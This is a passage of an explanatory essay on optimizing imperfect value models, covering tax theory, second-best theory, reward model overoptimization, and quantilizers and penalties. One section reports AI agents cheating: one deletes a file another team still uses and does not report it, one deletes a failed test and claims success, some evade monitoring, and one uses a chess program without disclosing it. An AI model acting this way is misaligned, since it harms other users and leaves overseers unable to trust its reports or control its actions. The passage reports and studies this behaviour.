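The formula maximizes the revenue from top earners, so it gives no weight to what they lose. If *g* is the value of an extra dollar to a top earner, relative to the value of a dollar of government revenue, the best rate becomes (1 − *g*)/(1 − *g* + *ae*). Diamond and Saez think *g* is small enough to ignore. If welfare rises with the logarithm of spending, a dollar is worth 3.9% as much to the average member of the top 1% as to a family with the median income. Setting *g* at 0.04 lowers the best rate by about one percentage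 point.

When incomes follow a Pareto distribution and *e* is constant, revenue from the top bracket is proportional to τ(1 − τ)^(*ae*). The table shows how much revenue the government loses, according to this formula, by setting the wrong rate instead of the best one.

| True *e* | Best rate | Loss at 42.5% | Loss at 54% | Loss at 73% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 80% | 30% | 17% | under 2% |
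| 0.25 | 73% | 23% | 10% | 0 |
| 0.57 | 54% | 5% | 0 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 43% | 0 | 6% | 38% |

The advice to raise the rate somewhat above 42.5% is right for any *e* below about 0.9, and most estimates are lower than that. The advice to set it at 73% is much less secure, because if *e* is 0.57, that rate brings in 10% less than the old rate did.

### The zero rate for the highest earner

In the 1970s Efraim Sadka and Jesus Seade showed that the same model implies a tax rate of zero on the last dollar the highest earner makes. Suppose the highest earner makes $100 million. If the government stops taxing income above that amount, it loses nothing, because nobody earns more than that. The highest earner might then choose to earn more, and would be better off.

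The formula gives the same answer. Suppose the second-highest earner makes $50 million and *e* is 0.25. For a threshold just above $50 million, *a* is 100/50 = 2 and the best rate is 67%. The rate drops to 29% at a threshold of $90 million, where *a* is 10, and to 4% at $99 million, where *a* is 100. As the threshold approaches $100 million, *a* grows without limit and the rate falls to zero.

In this example, the fall happens entirely between the two highest incomes. Diamond and Saez report that the 400 Americans with the highest incomes in 2007 each made at least $138.8 million and averaged $344.8 million. These figures make *a* about 1.67 and the best rate about 71%, which is far above zero even for this group.

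A government doesn't know in advance how much the country's highest earner will make. Diamond and Saez show that if the government knows only that incomes will be drawn from a Pareto distribution, the ordinary formula still applies. The zero rate therefore fails their second condition, because it depends on the government knowing the top income.

### Work incentives for low earners

A different simplification matters for people with low incomes. The Mirrlees model assumes that taxes affect how much people work but not whether they take a job. Under that assumption, the best policy is to give the most support to people with no earnings and withdraw it quickly as they earn. In one of Diamond and Saez's examples, people who start work lose 80 cents of support for each dollar they earn.

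Studies of low earners find that taxes and benefits strongly affect whether people work, but there is much less evidence that they affect how many hours people work. If they affect only whether people work, and the government values an extra dollar for low-paid workers more than a dollar of revenue, it should give those workers more than it gives people without jobs. Under these assumptions, adding the choice of whether to work changes the model's recommendation from a high tax on taking a job to a subsidy. The United States does something similar through a tax credit for low-paid workers, and expansions of the credit drew single mothers into work.

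### The zero tax on capital

Kenneth Judd in 1985 and Christophe Chamley in 1986 concluded that governments should eventually stop taxing income from capital, such as interest and dividends. Judd's result held even for a government that cared only about workers who owned no capital.

The usual explanation is that the tax compounds. At an interest rate of 5%, a 30% tax on interest leaves a saver with 13.4% less after 10 years and 43.8% less after 40. Over a long enough period it takes nearly everything, so a permanent tax heavily discourages saving for the distant future.

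Diamond and Saez object that this matters only if people plan rationally over very long periods, including their descendants' lifetimes. In practice, self-control and the default settings of pension plans strongly influence saving, which also makes it harder to say which preferences a government should satisfy. People leave money to their children for many reasons, and some do so only because they die earlier than expected. Diamond and Saez add that the same models favour a heavy one-off tax on existing wealth, a result that policy debates largely ignore.

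They also reject a 1976 theorem by Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz, which implies that a government with a well-designed tax on earnings has no reason to tax savings. The theorem assumes that people with the same income would save the same share of it, whatever their earning ability. If people with higher earning ability tend to save more, the government can learn more about ability from savings than from earnings alone, and taxing savings helps with redistribution. Exempting capital income also encourages people to relabel their wages as capital income. After Finland introduced a lower tax rate for capital income in 1993, self-employed people reported significant amounts of their labour income as capital income.

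#### An error inside the original models

Straub and Werning (2020), in *Positive Long-Run Capital Taxation*, showed that the zero tax does not generally follow even from the original assumptions.

In Judd's main model, workers spend everything they earn, capitalists live off their capital, and the government taxes capital to support the workers. The best policy depends on how readily capitalists postpone spending when saving pays better, a quantity called the intertemporal elasticity of substitution. If it is below one, capitalists who expect higher taxes later spend less and save more now. The extra capital raises wages and tax revenue in the meantime. The government therefore does best by promising taxes that keep rising, and the tax ends up high rather than at zero. If the elasticity is above one, the calculated tax does fall to zero, but this can take centuries.

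Judd's proof assumed that the economy settles into a steady state with positive capital and consumption, and that certain quantities in the calculation also settle down. Straub and Werning point out that this comes close to assuming the conclusion. When the elasticity is below one, which they say economists widely consider more plausible, the economy never reaches such a state under the best policy. Sanchirico (2020), in *Why the Optimal Long-Run Tax Rate on Capital is Zero…or Very High*, likewise traces Judd's result to an implicit assumption about how saving responds to tax.

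The corrected result is no better as advice. In one of Straub and Werning's examples, with an elasticity of 0.8, capital falls over about 200 years to the lowest level that can sustain the economy. The yearly tax on wealth approaches about 85%, and workers' consumption approaches zero. A government that cares only about workers accepts this partly because the model discounts the future by 5% a year, so welfare 200 years from now counts for less than 1/28,000 as much as welfare today. Straub and Werning don't recommend this policy or take a stand on which model is right.

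### Disagreement about the inputs

Mankiw and colleagues draw different lessons from the same theory. They think the best tax rates could decline at high incomes, and that a flat tax with an equal grant to everyone could be close to the best system.

The dispute is partly about the shape of the top of the ability distribution. Early simulations used a lognormal distribution, which has fewer people at the very top than a Pareto distribution. With fewer people there, *a* keeps rising with the threshold, so the best rate keeps falling. Mankiw and colleagues fitted both distributions to survey data on hourly wages above $43 and could barely tell them apart. In their simulations, tax rates declined slightly with the lognormal distribution but rose from an income of about $50,000 when a Pareto tail was added. A distribution mostly between the two gave nearly everyone a rate of 48% to 50%.

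Diamond and Saez reply that the wage data don't go high enough to settle the question. The survey includes few very high earners and doesn't report their exact pay, whereas tax returns show directly that *a* is stable far above that range. Diamond and Saez have the better evidence on this point, at least for American incomes in the 2000s. They also object that the argument for a flat tax ignores the decision whether to work.

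How much the government should care about inequality is, as Mankiw and colleagues say, a normative question, and better data can't settle it. The formula for the top rate represents this judgement with *g*, the value of a dollar to a top earner relative to its value to the government. If *g* is 72%, the best rate is about 42.5%, which the United States already had. Some people also reject the idea that taxes should depend on ability to pay and think they should reflect the benefits each person receives from the government, a view that no value of *g* can represent.

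Estimates of *e* also vary widely. Neisser (2021), in *The Elasticity of Taxable Income*, analysed 1,720 estimates from 61 studies and found that results depended on the researchers' methods and that selective reporting was common. In a summary for the website Austaxpolicy, she gives typical estimates from 0.074 to 0.827, which imply best top rates from 90% down to 45%. A more recent study by Dufour, Michaud and Smart, reported in TaxProf Blog's *New Evidence on the Elasticity of Taxable Income* (2026), found that people with higher incomes responded more to changes in top rates.

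### The Lucas critique

Even a perfect estimate of *e* might not stay correct. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that patterns of behaviour observed under one policy do not reliably predict the effects of another, because people change how they make decisions when the policy changes. His argument, now called the Lucas critique, resembles Goodhart's remark a year earlier about monetary policy.

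The elasticity *e* partly measures how easily people can avoid tax. In 2002, Jonathan Gruber and Emmanuel Saez estimated high earners' *e* at 0.57 for taxable income but only 0.17 for income before deductions. The formula gives a best rate of 54% with the first figure and 80% with the second. If the government abolishes the deductions, the best rate moves from 54% towards 80%. Diamond and Saez therefore say that the part of *e* due to avoidance is not a fixed fact about people. Neisser also finds that estimates of *e* vary with the setting.

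Some of the measured response to a tax change is only a change in when or how people report income. American executives rushed to exercise stock options in 1992, before a tax increase in 1993. A study that compared the two years would find a large drop in income, although the government had taxed much of the missing income in 1992. De Rosa, Leites and Rueda found an elasticity of 0.77 among the top 1% in Uruguay after a 2012 reform of the tax on labour income. Some people also stopped paying that tax, mostly by moving their income into another tax base, where the government could still collect part of the lost revenue.

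A government that uses the formula with a fixed *e* may therefore choose a low top rate when it would do better to close loopholes and then raise the rate. It may also set the rate too high. Moving from 42.5% to 73% cuts the share that top earners keep by more than half, which gives them a much stronger reason to find new loopholes, so an elasticity measured at 42.5% may be too low for predicting what happens at 73%.

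### The theory of the second best

The formulas so far describe the best policy when the government can adjust everything it needs to. In 1956 Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster asked what happens when it can't. Suppose a factory with a monopoly also pollutes a river. It sells *q* units at a price of 12 − *q*, each unit costs 2 to make, and the pollution from each unit causes harm worth 6. Monopolies normally produce too little, and polluters too much. The table gives the net value to society, which is what the goods are worth to buyers minus production costs and the harm from pollution.

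| Policy | Units produced | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 7.5 |
| Break up the monopoly | 10 | −10 |
| Tax pollution at 6 per unit | 2 | 6 |
| Do both | 4 | 8 |

The best policy is to tax the pollution and open the monopoly to competition, but either reform alone is worse than doing nothing. If the government can't tax the pollution, it should leave the monopoly in place.

Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, explains the general theorem. Let *F* be a measure of value that depends on the amounts of *n* goods, and let *G* = 0 describe which combinations are feasible. Write *F*<sub>i</sub> and *G*<sub>i</sub> for the effect on *F* and *G* of a little more of good *i*. At the best feasible point, every good satisfies

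*F*<sub>i</sub>/*F*<sub>n</sub> = *G*<sub>i</sub>/*G*<sub>n</sub>.

This means that the rate at which people would willingly trade one good for another equals the rate at which the economy can convert one into the other. Now suppose something prevents this for good 1, so that *F*<sub>1</sub>/*F*<sub>n</sub> = *kG*<sub>1</sub>/*G*<sub>n</sub> with *k* different from 1. The best remaining point satisfies

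*F*<sub>i</sub>/*F*<sub>n</sub> = (β*G*<sub>i</sub> + μ*H*<sub>i</sub>)/(β*G*<sub>n</sub> + μ*H*<sub>n</sub>).

Here β and μ measure how much the original limit and the new constraint restrict value, and *H*<sub>i</sub> is the effect of a little more of good *i* on the new constraint. Because of the *H* terms, the original conditions generally no longer hold for the other goods, even though the government could still meet them.

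*Assessing Ideal Theories* (Wiens, 2015) describes an economy with apples, bananas and coconuts. A monopoly charges $3 for coconuts that cost $1.50 to produce, so people buy too few of them. If bananas are a close substitute for coconuts, a small tax on bananas could be better than keeping apples and bananas at cost price, because it would push people back towards coconuts.

#### What the theorem says about ideals

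Wiens argues that political philosophers misread the theorem when they cite it, as they often do, against ideal theories of justice on the grounds that such theories assume unrealistic conditions. The theorem applies when one of the conditions derived from a model goes unmet, not whenever one of the model's assumptions is false. So the false assumptions in the Mirrlees model are not enough to make the theorem apply. It applies if a government can't carry out part of the policy derived from the model, in which case carrying out the rest may no longer be best.

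Even then, only some obstacles cause trouble. Wiens scores imaginary societies by multiplying their levels of freedom, equality and security, and assumes that more of one means less of the others. The ideal society has 0.67 of freedom and 0.76 each of equality and security. If equality can't exceed 0.6, the best society has the same freedom and 0.96 of security, much as one would expect. The theorem's warning applies to obstacles that prevent the right balance between two goods. Wiens illustrates it with a rule that sets the ratio of freedom to security at twice its ideal, which also moves the ratio of freedom to equality away from its ideal. This example is weaker than the coconut case, because in his equations the rule makes the ideal ratio of freedom to equality impossible to meet.

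The philosopher Schwarz, in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, limits the theorem further. The theorem does not apply if the goods are separable, meaning that the value of each doesn't depend on the others and the limits on what is feasible have a similar structure. Economists doubt that a real economy with thousands of products meets this condition, but Schwarz thinks the things people value for their own sake may be separable in value. If they are, and more of each is always better, the best achievable outcome may still be the one closest to the ideal.

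This depends on how one measures closeness. If the closest policy is the one that loses the least value in total, the claim is almost true by definition, and a government would need to know the true value of each outcome to apply it. A government that counts how many of the ideal policies it has adopted is using a proxy for closeness, and in the factory example that proxy would lead it to break up the monopoly.

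Real tax systems are far from any theoretical optimum, so governments usually face second-best problems. In *Policy Lessons from Optimal Tax Theory*, Boadway (2009) notes that in these cases it isn't even obvious which way to depart from the standard rules. He concludes that the theory offers "insights, not categorical policy prescriptions", but he finds a reasonably strong case for taxing capital income because several different models support it.

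## Experiments with learned models of human preference

Fisheries managers and tax economists wrote their value models by hand and could rarely test what would happen if someone optimized them fully. AI developers usually train theirs on people's judgements, and they can optimize the same model repeatedly, harder each time, to see when the results get worse.

To build a reward model, developers start with a language model, which is a program trained to predict the next word of a text. They replace the part that predicts words with one that gives each answer a single score. People then compare pairs of answers to the same question. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the question is who the president of South Africa is. One answer names Jacob Zuma, the other names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source, and the person prefers the second. Training adjusts the reward model's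 scores to make people's choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry rule. The developers then use the scores to improve a language model by reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually maximize

average score − τ × *D*,

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the trained model's answers from those of the starting model, and τ sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, the language model may drift far from where it started and exploit the reward model's mistakes.

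### The overoptimization curves

To find out when more optimization starts to do harm, researchers need to know the true value of many thousands of answers, and human judgements are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and compared 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

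They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, with no penalty in most runs. The other was best-of-*n* selection, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. For best-of-*n*, *D* is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so it grows slowly as *n* increases. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If *d* is the square root of *D*, the gold score closely followed

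*d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n*, and

*d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning.

The starting model scores zero. Roughly, α measures how fast the gold score rises at first, and β measures how strongly further optimization counteracts the gain. Each method has its own α and β. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log *d* = α/β − 1. The table shows the best-of-*n* curve for the illustrative values α = 0.8 and β = 0.2.

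| Answers to choose from (*n*) | Divergence (*D*) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.53 |

Choosing among 60,000 answers instead of 100 loses a third of the gain over no selection. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for *n* up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. They warn that the formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting model, where it rises infinitely steeply.

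Larger proxies were safer to optimize. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same across proxy sizes, while β fell steadily as the proxy grew. If α is 1, for example, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the peak gold score by about a third and moves the peak further from the starting model.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons gave a substantial improvement, but training four times on the same comparisons gave none.

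The size of the language model being optimized mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because its answers were better to begin with, but the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for both. The researchers had expected the larger model to overoptimize sooner. They tried only these two sizes.

Divergence is a poor way to compare optimization pressure between reinforcement learning and best-of-*n*, because reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model for the same improvement. When the researchers compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the gold-score curves looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak. Penalizing divergence did not raise the gold score at any given divergence. It had the same effect as stopping early, although the researchers say this may depend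 on the training settings.

Independent, normally distributed errors would have slowed the rise in the gold score but not reversed it. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mostly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping. Gao and colleagues had seen language models trained this way give very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

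### What the stand-in leaves out

The gold model is also a model of human judgement. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, because the experiment measures how far a proxy departs from its labels, but not how far the labels depart from what people want. People can choose an answer that only appears good. In a 2017 experiment, a simulated robot hand learned from human feedback to place itself between a ball and the camera so that it appeared to be grasping the ball. A gold model trained on such judgements would give this trick a high score, and so would a proxy that copied the gold model perfectly.

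The proxies and the gold model were also built from the same family of language models and may share mistakes. A proxy could therefore agree more closely with the gold model than with people, which would make overoptimization look milder than it is. The gold model always chose the answer it scored higher, while people contradict themselves and one another. The language models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, so the curves may not hold for models that can.

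Overoptimization also occurs when humans judge the results, though experiments have measured it in less detail. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues trained language models to summarize posts from an internet forum and asked people to compare the results with summaries written by humans. A little optimization improved the summaries, but with much more, people liked them less even as the reward model predicted that they would like them more. These results don't establish that the 2022 formulas describe human judgements.

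### How far more data can help

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one and test it with newer and larger models. They start from a simple mathematical model in which the true values of answers are normally distributed. Each comparison involves two answers, so *M* comparisons give information about at most 2*M* of them. The best of 2*M* random answers is, on average, at most √(2 log 2*M*) standard deviations better than a typical one. No optimizer can do better than that on average, because the comparisons give no information about the remaining answers.

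A similar proof limits the gain from moving a given distance. An optimizer whose divergence from the starting model is *D* can gain at most √(2*D*) standard deviations. The smaller of the two limits applies, so the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *D*).

This agrees with the first part of Gao's best-of-*n* curve, where the gain is proportional to the square root of *D*. It also implies that the first limit rises very slowly with more data. Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the limit by 37%, from about 3.8 standard deviations to about 5.2.

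A gold model with 70 billion parameters compared answers to 1,000 questions on subjects such as programming and mathematics. The researchers trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons, then used each proxy to choose among up to 8,192 answers to new questions. The highest gold score reached with each proxy closely fitted the predicted curve. For the smallest proxies, the curve accounted for 99% of the variation, compared with 57% for a straight line. The fit was nearly as good when the researchers added enough randomness to change a third of the gold model's choices.

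The data can't always distinguish the square root of log *M* from log *M*, which fitted almost as well for the smallest proxies. The researchers also increased the amount of data by adding questions, each with 300 comparisons, so 600 comparisons covered only two questions. Some of the improvement may have come from a greater variety of questions, and more comparisons about the same questions might help less. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human judges and with language models trained on the proxy to future work.

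Their theory also describes a case where strong optimization does no harm. The ideal proxy in their proof scores each answer at its expected true value given all the comparisons. Raising the average score on this proxy raises expected true value by the same amount, so true value levels off but doesn't fall. The proxy is safe because it gives an unfamiliar answer only an average score, much as Smith and Winkler's use of Bayes' rule lowers estimates that rest on little evidence. Real reward models have no such guarantee and may give unfamiliar answers very high scores.

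Some developers skip the reward model and train a language model directly on people's comparisons, but this doesn't remove the problem. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Rafailov and colleagues that found a similar rise and fall with these methods.

### When true reward falls and when it doesn't

Language models are too complicated for researchers to trace exactly why true value falls. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) used small simulated worlds, such as a grid that an agent crosses from one corner to another. In each world they picked a true reward function and a second one at random, then blended the two in different proportions to make proxies. They optimized each proxy with increasing pressure.

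True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. In the rest, full optimization never left the agent with less true reward than weaker optimization did. Its regret could still be high, because true reward can stop rising well below its maximum. The percentage also depends on how the researchers made their environments and proxies, so it is not an estimate of how often real proxies fail.

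Karwowski and colleagues explain the fall in true reward with geometry. They describe an agent's behaviour by how often it takes each action in each situation, counting later actions for less. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space with many dimensions, where all possible behaviours form a shape with flat sides and each reward function is a direction. The optimizer moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, and true reward rises too as long as that direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's direction. When the optimizer reaches a side of the shape, it has to turn and move along it. The new direction still raises the proxy but may lower true reward.

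For a two-dimensional example, suppose a school adds *x* hours of discussion and *y* hours of exam practice a week. The true value is 3*x* + *y*, and the proxy is *x* + 3*y*. The proxy rises fastest if the school adds three hours of practice for every hour of discussion. One school can add at most four hours in total, and another can add at most three hours of each activity.

| Limit | Stage | Discussion | Practice | Proxy | True value |
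|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four hours in total | Reaches the limit | 1 | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| Four hours in total | Proxy at its maximum | 0 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| Three hours of each | Reaches the limit | 1 | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| Three hours of each | Proxy at its maximum | 3 | 3 | 12 | 12 |

The two schools use the same proxy and reach the same limit point, but further optimization harms the first and doubles true value in the second. The first school has to replace discussion with any practice it adds. The second has no more practice hours to add, so it can raise the proxy only by adding discussion.

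#### A provably safe stopping point

The same geometry gives a rule for when to stop optimizing. Suppose the developer knows only that the true reward function's direction is within an angle θ of the proxy's. As optimization continues, the proxy rises by less and less for each unit of change in behaviour. The developer should stop when this rate falls below sin θ times the rate that would be possible without limits. Past that point, further optimization would reduce the reward under at least one function within that angle, which could be the true one.

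In the timetable example, the angle is about 53 degrees, with a sine of 0.8. Before the school reaches a limit, the proxy rises by 3.16 per unit of distance, so the school should stop when the rate falls below 0.8 times that, or 2.53. Along the four-hour limit the rate is only 1.41, so the school stops there with a true value of 6 and avoids the drop to 4. But the rule also stops the second school at 6, because that school's rate falls to 1, and it gets only half the value it could have had.

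When Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in simulated worlds, it prevented every fall in true reward, but on average it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of world. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward function. The rule therefore suits cases where a fall would be much worse than a missed improvement.

The rule also needs a reliable upper limit on the angle. If the true angle is larger than the developer assumes, the rule may allow as much harm as unrestricted optimization. Developers could estimate the angle by asking experts to judge some of the agent's behaviour, but those judgements would have to be good evidence of true value. For large systems, measuring how often the agent takes each action in each situation also takes substantial resources and gives imprecise results.

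### AI agents that exploit the letter of a task

By 2026, developers were using language models as agents that carry out long tasks with software tools, and researchers had begun to measure how often these agents cheat. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives further results from the same test.

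| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent had to free up storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The estimates are imprecise. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also cheated in 4.1% of runs, Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance.

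Agents also misbehave in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions in which agents wrote software. In about 2% of them, the agent seriously misrepresented its success. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then announced that it had converted the set. A similar share of sessions involved serious attempts to evade monitoring.

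These percentages depend on what researchers count as cheating and how they look for it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts actions that break an explicit rule or go outside the permitted scope of a test. It uses another AI model to search the records for such actions, and treats the rates as minimums because that model may miss some.

The wording of the task can matter even more. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told GPT-6 Astra that a test would measure its ability to play chess, and gave it access to a chess program. The model used the program in all 20 attempts and never disclosed this. When Hoang defined "your own ability" as what the model could work out by itself, the model used the program in none of five attempts. It may have used the program at first partly because it misunderstood ambiguous instructions, but that doesn't explain why it never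 mentioned the program.

In the overoptimization experiments, Gao and colleagues varied the pressure on a known proxy and measured true value at each step. Gray Swan tests finished agents, whose behaviour reflects all of their training, and reports how often they cheat. It does not measure how that rate changes under harder optimization or how much value is lost when agents cheat.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes exploiting features that a scorer rewards, such as length or flattery, from tampering with the tests, tools or records that the score depends on. An agent that rewrites a test has not exploited an error in a model of what people want, so developers could stop it by protecting the test file, without changing any value model.

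Language models also exploit flaws in their reward models without breaking any rule. For example, a model that pads its answers because its reward model scores longer answers higher would not be counted as cheating. A low cheating rate is good evidence that an agent respects the limits of its task, but weak evidence that the value model used to train it is safe to optimize further.

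## Limiting how hard a model is optimized

Someone who can't tell whether a value model is safe to maximize can still use it while pushing less hard for high scores. Researchers have proposed several rules for this. None requires a perfect model, but each requires some other knowledge, such as how much harm people's ordinary behaviour does.

### Choosing at random from ordinary options

In a 2016 workshop paper, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer as an alternative to the maximizer. It starts from a baseline, meaning a set of actions and how often a trusted source, such as a person, takes each one. It ranks these actions by the value model and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*, weighted by baseline frequency. It copies the baseline when *q* = 1 and becomes a maximizer limited to baseline actions as *q* approaches zero.

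A school authority could use existing schools as its baseline. The example of the three teaching plans takes its numbers from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*. In it, 2% of schools drill their pupils, and the model wrongly ranks drilling first. With *q* = 0.1, the top tenth consists of that 2% and another 8% that follow plan A, the best plan. Choosing at random from that tenth, the authority would pick drilling one time in five.

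| *q* | Chance of drilling | Average model score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 0.02 | 100% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Taylor proved a limit on the harm a quantilizer can do. Let *p*(*a*) be the baseline probability of action *a*, and let *h*(*a*) be its hidden harm, the amount by which the model overrates it. The quantilizer drops the lower-ranked actions and scales up the rest by a factor of at most 1/*q*, so it takes action *a* with a probability of at most *p*(*a*)/*q*. If no harm is negative, its expected harm is at most

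Σ *h*(*a*)*p*(*a*)/*q* = (1/*q*) × the baseline's expected harm.

With *q* = 0.1, the expected harm is at most ten times that of the baseline behaviour. If the baseline behaviour has a one in a million chance of causing a disaster, the quantilizer's chance is at most one in 100,000, no matter where the model's errors are.

According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, no other strategy with the same guarantee as the quantilizer does better on the value model. A strategy that took some action more than 1/*q* times as often as the baseline would break the guarantee if all the harm came from that action. The quantilizer gives the top-ranked actions as much probability as this limit allows.

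Cross and colleagues cite their theorems about catastrophic proxies as a reason to build systems of this kind. But the guarantee is only useful if the baseline is safe. If ordinary behaviour leads to disaster one time in twenty, the guarantee for *q* = 0.1 only limits the chance of disaster to 50%. *Embedded Agency* also asks how anyone would estimate the expected error or decide how much risk to accept.

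#### When the model underrates some actions

The proof assumes that the model never underrates an action. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) drops this assumption. Suppose half the baseline actions are 10 points better than the model's scores and half are 10 points worse. The errors average zero, so the baseline looks harmless, but the quantilizer may choose only from the bad half. Carey proves that if the errors can be any size in either direction, only copying the baseline has a guarantee. If the model can underrate actions by any amount but overrate them only up to a known limit, either copying the baseline or plain maximizing has the best guarantee.

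Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward, so the maximizer leaned until it fell over. A quantilizer that imitated the top 1% of human demonstrations did much better than one that imitated all of them. In the other two tasks, driving a car out of a valley and playing pinball, quantilizers did better than maximizers but somewhat worse than plain imitation. Only the pinball task met the conditions of Taylor's guarantee, so the experiments don't show that quantilizers do best when those conditions hold.

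#### Repeated choices

MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Suppose a trader sells shares on a randomly chosen tenth of days, and the market crashes only if the trader sells six days in a row. The chance of a crash over any given six days is one in a million. A quantilizer that chooses separately each day with *q* = 0.1, using a model that scores selling highest, sells every day and causes the crash. If it chose a whole six-day plan at once, the chance of a crash would be at most ten in a million, but it would need a baseline for whole plans.

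Another worry is that an agent looking for a good enough option might build a maximizer to do the work. A quantilizer will rarely do this if people in the baseline rarely do. For the same reason, it will rarely choose a brilliant plan that hardly anyone has tried, and it will never choose one outside the baseline.

A quantilizer can also work without human examples. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes an agent that sometimes observes false rewards. The agent explores every situation, then settles in one chosen at random from those with high observed rewards. If 99 of these are good and one has a false reading, the agent has a 1% chance of choosing the false one. A maximizer would always choose that one if its reading were the highest. This method works only if the agent can explore safely and false readings are rare among the high ones.

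### Penalties for departing from a baseline

AI developers more often use the penalty τ × *D*, where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model. The behaviour that maximizes the average score minus this penalty is the one given by the formula for optimization pressure with *k* = 1/τ. For the teaching plans, setting τ = 1/30 gives an average true value of 0.86, but τ = 1/200 gives 0.55, which is worse than leaving the schools alone.

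The developer therefore needs a well-chosen τ and a baseline good enough to stay near. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that a strong penalty keeps the system close to a poor baseline, while a weaker one lets it exploit the proxy's errors again.

#### Heavy-tailed errors

Even a strong penalty for departing from the baseline can fail if very large errors are common enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if errors have heavy tails, a system can achieve any average score while staying arbitrarily close to the baseline. It does this by behaving normally nearly all the time and very occasionally producing an output with an enormous error.

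For example, suppose the chance that an answer's error exceeds *t* is 1/*t*³, so one answer in a thousand has an error above 10. The table shows three ways to raise the average score by 150.

| Errors the system exploits | Share of its answers | Divergence (*D*) |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10,000 | 1% | 0.22 |
| Above 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.027 |
| Above 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.003 |

In the last row, 99.99% of the answers are ordinary. If true value has light tails, its average hardly changes, even though the score has risen enormously and the penalty is close to zero. A stronger penalty only leads the system to exploit rarer and larger errors.

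Kwa and colleagues also prove that relaxing the penalty raises expected true value without limit if true value and error are independent, both have light tails, and true value has no upper limit. They checked two public reward models and found mostly light-tailed scores, which suggests light-tailed errors. They also searched for texts with extreme scores. If a language model wrote the highest-scoring text they found 1% of the time, its average score would rise by only about 0.02, at a divergence of about 13.

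Kwa and colleagues had to reconcile this with experiments by Gao and colleagues in which true value fell. Their explanation is that error and true value are probably not independent, since answers that exploit a reward model may be worse in other ways. They conclude that the penalty alone can't explain why training on imperfect reward models has worked so far.

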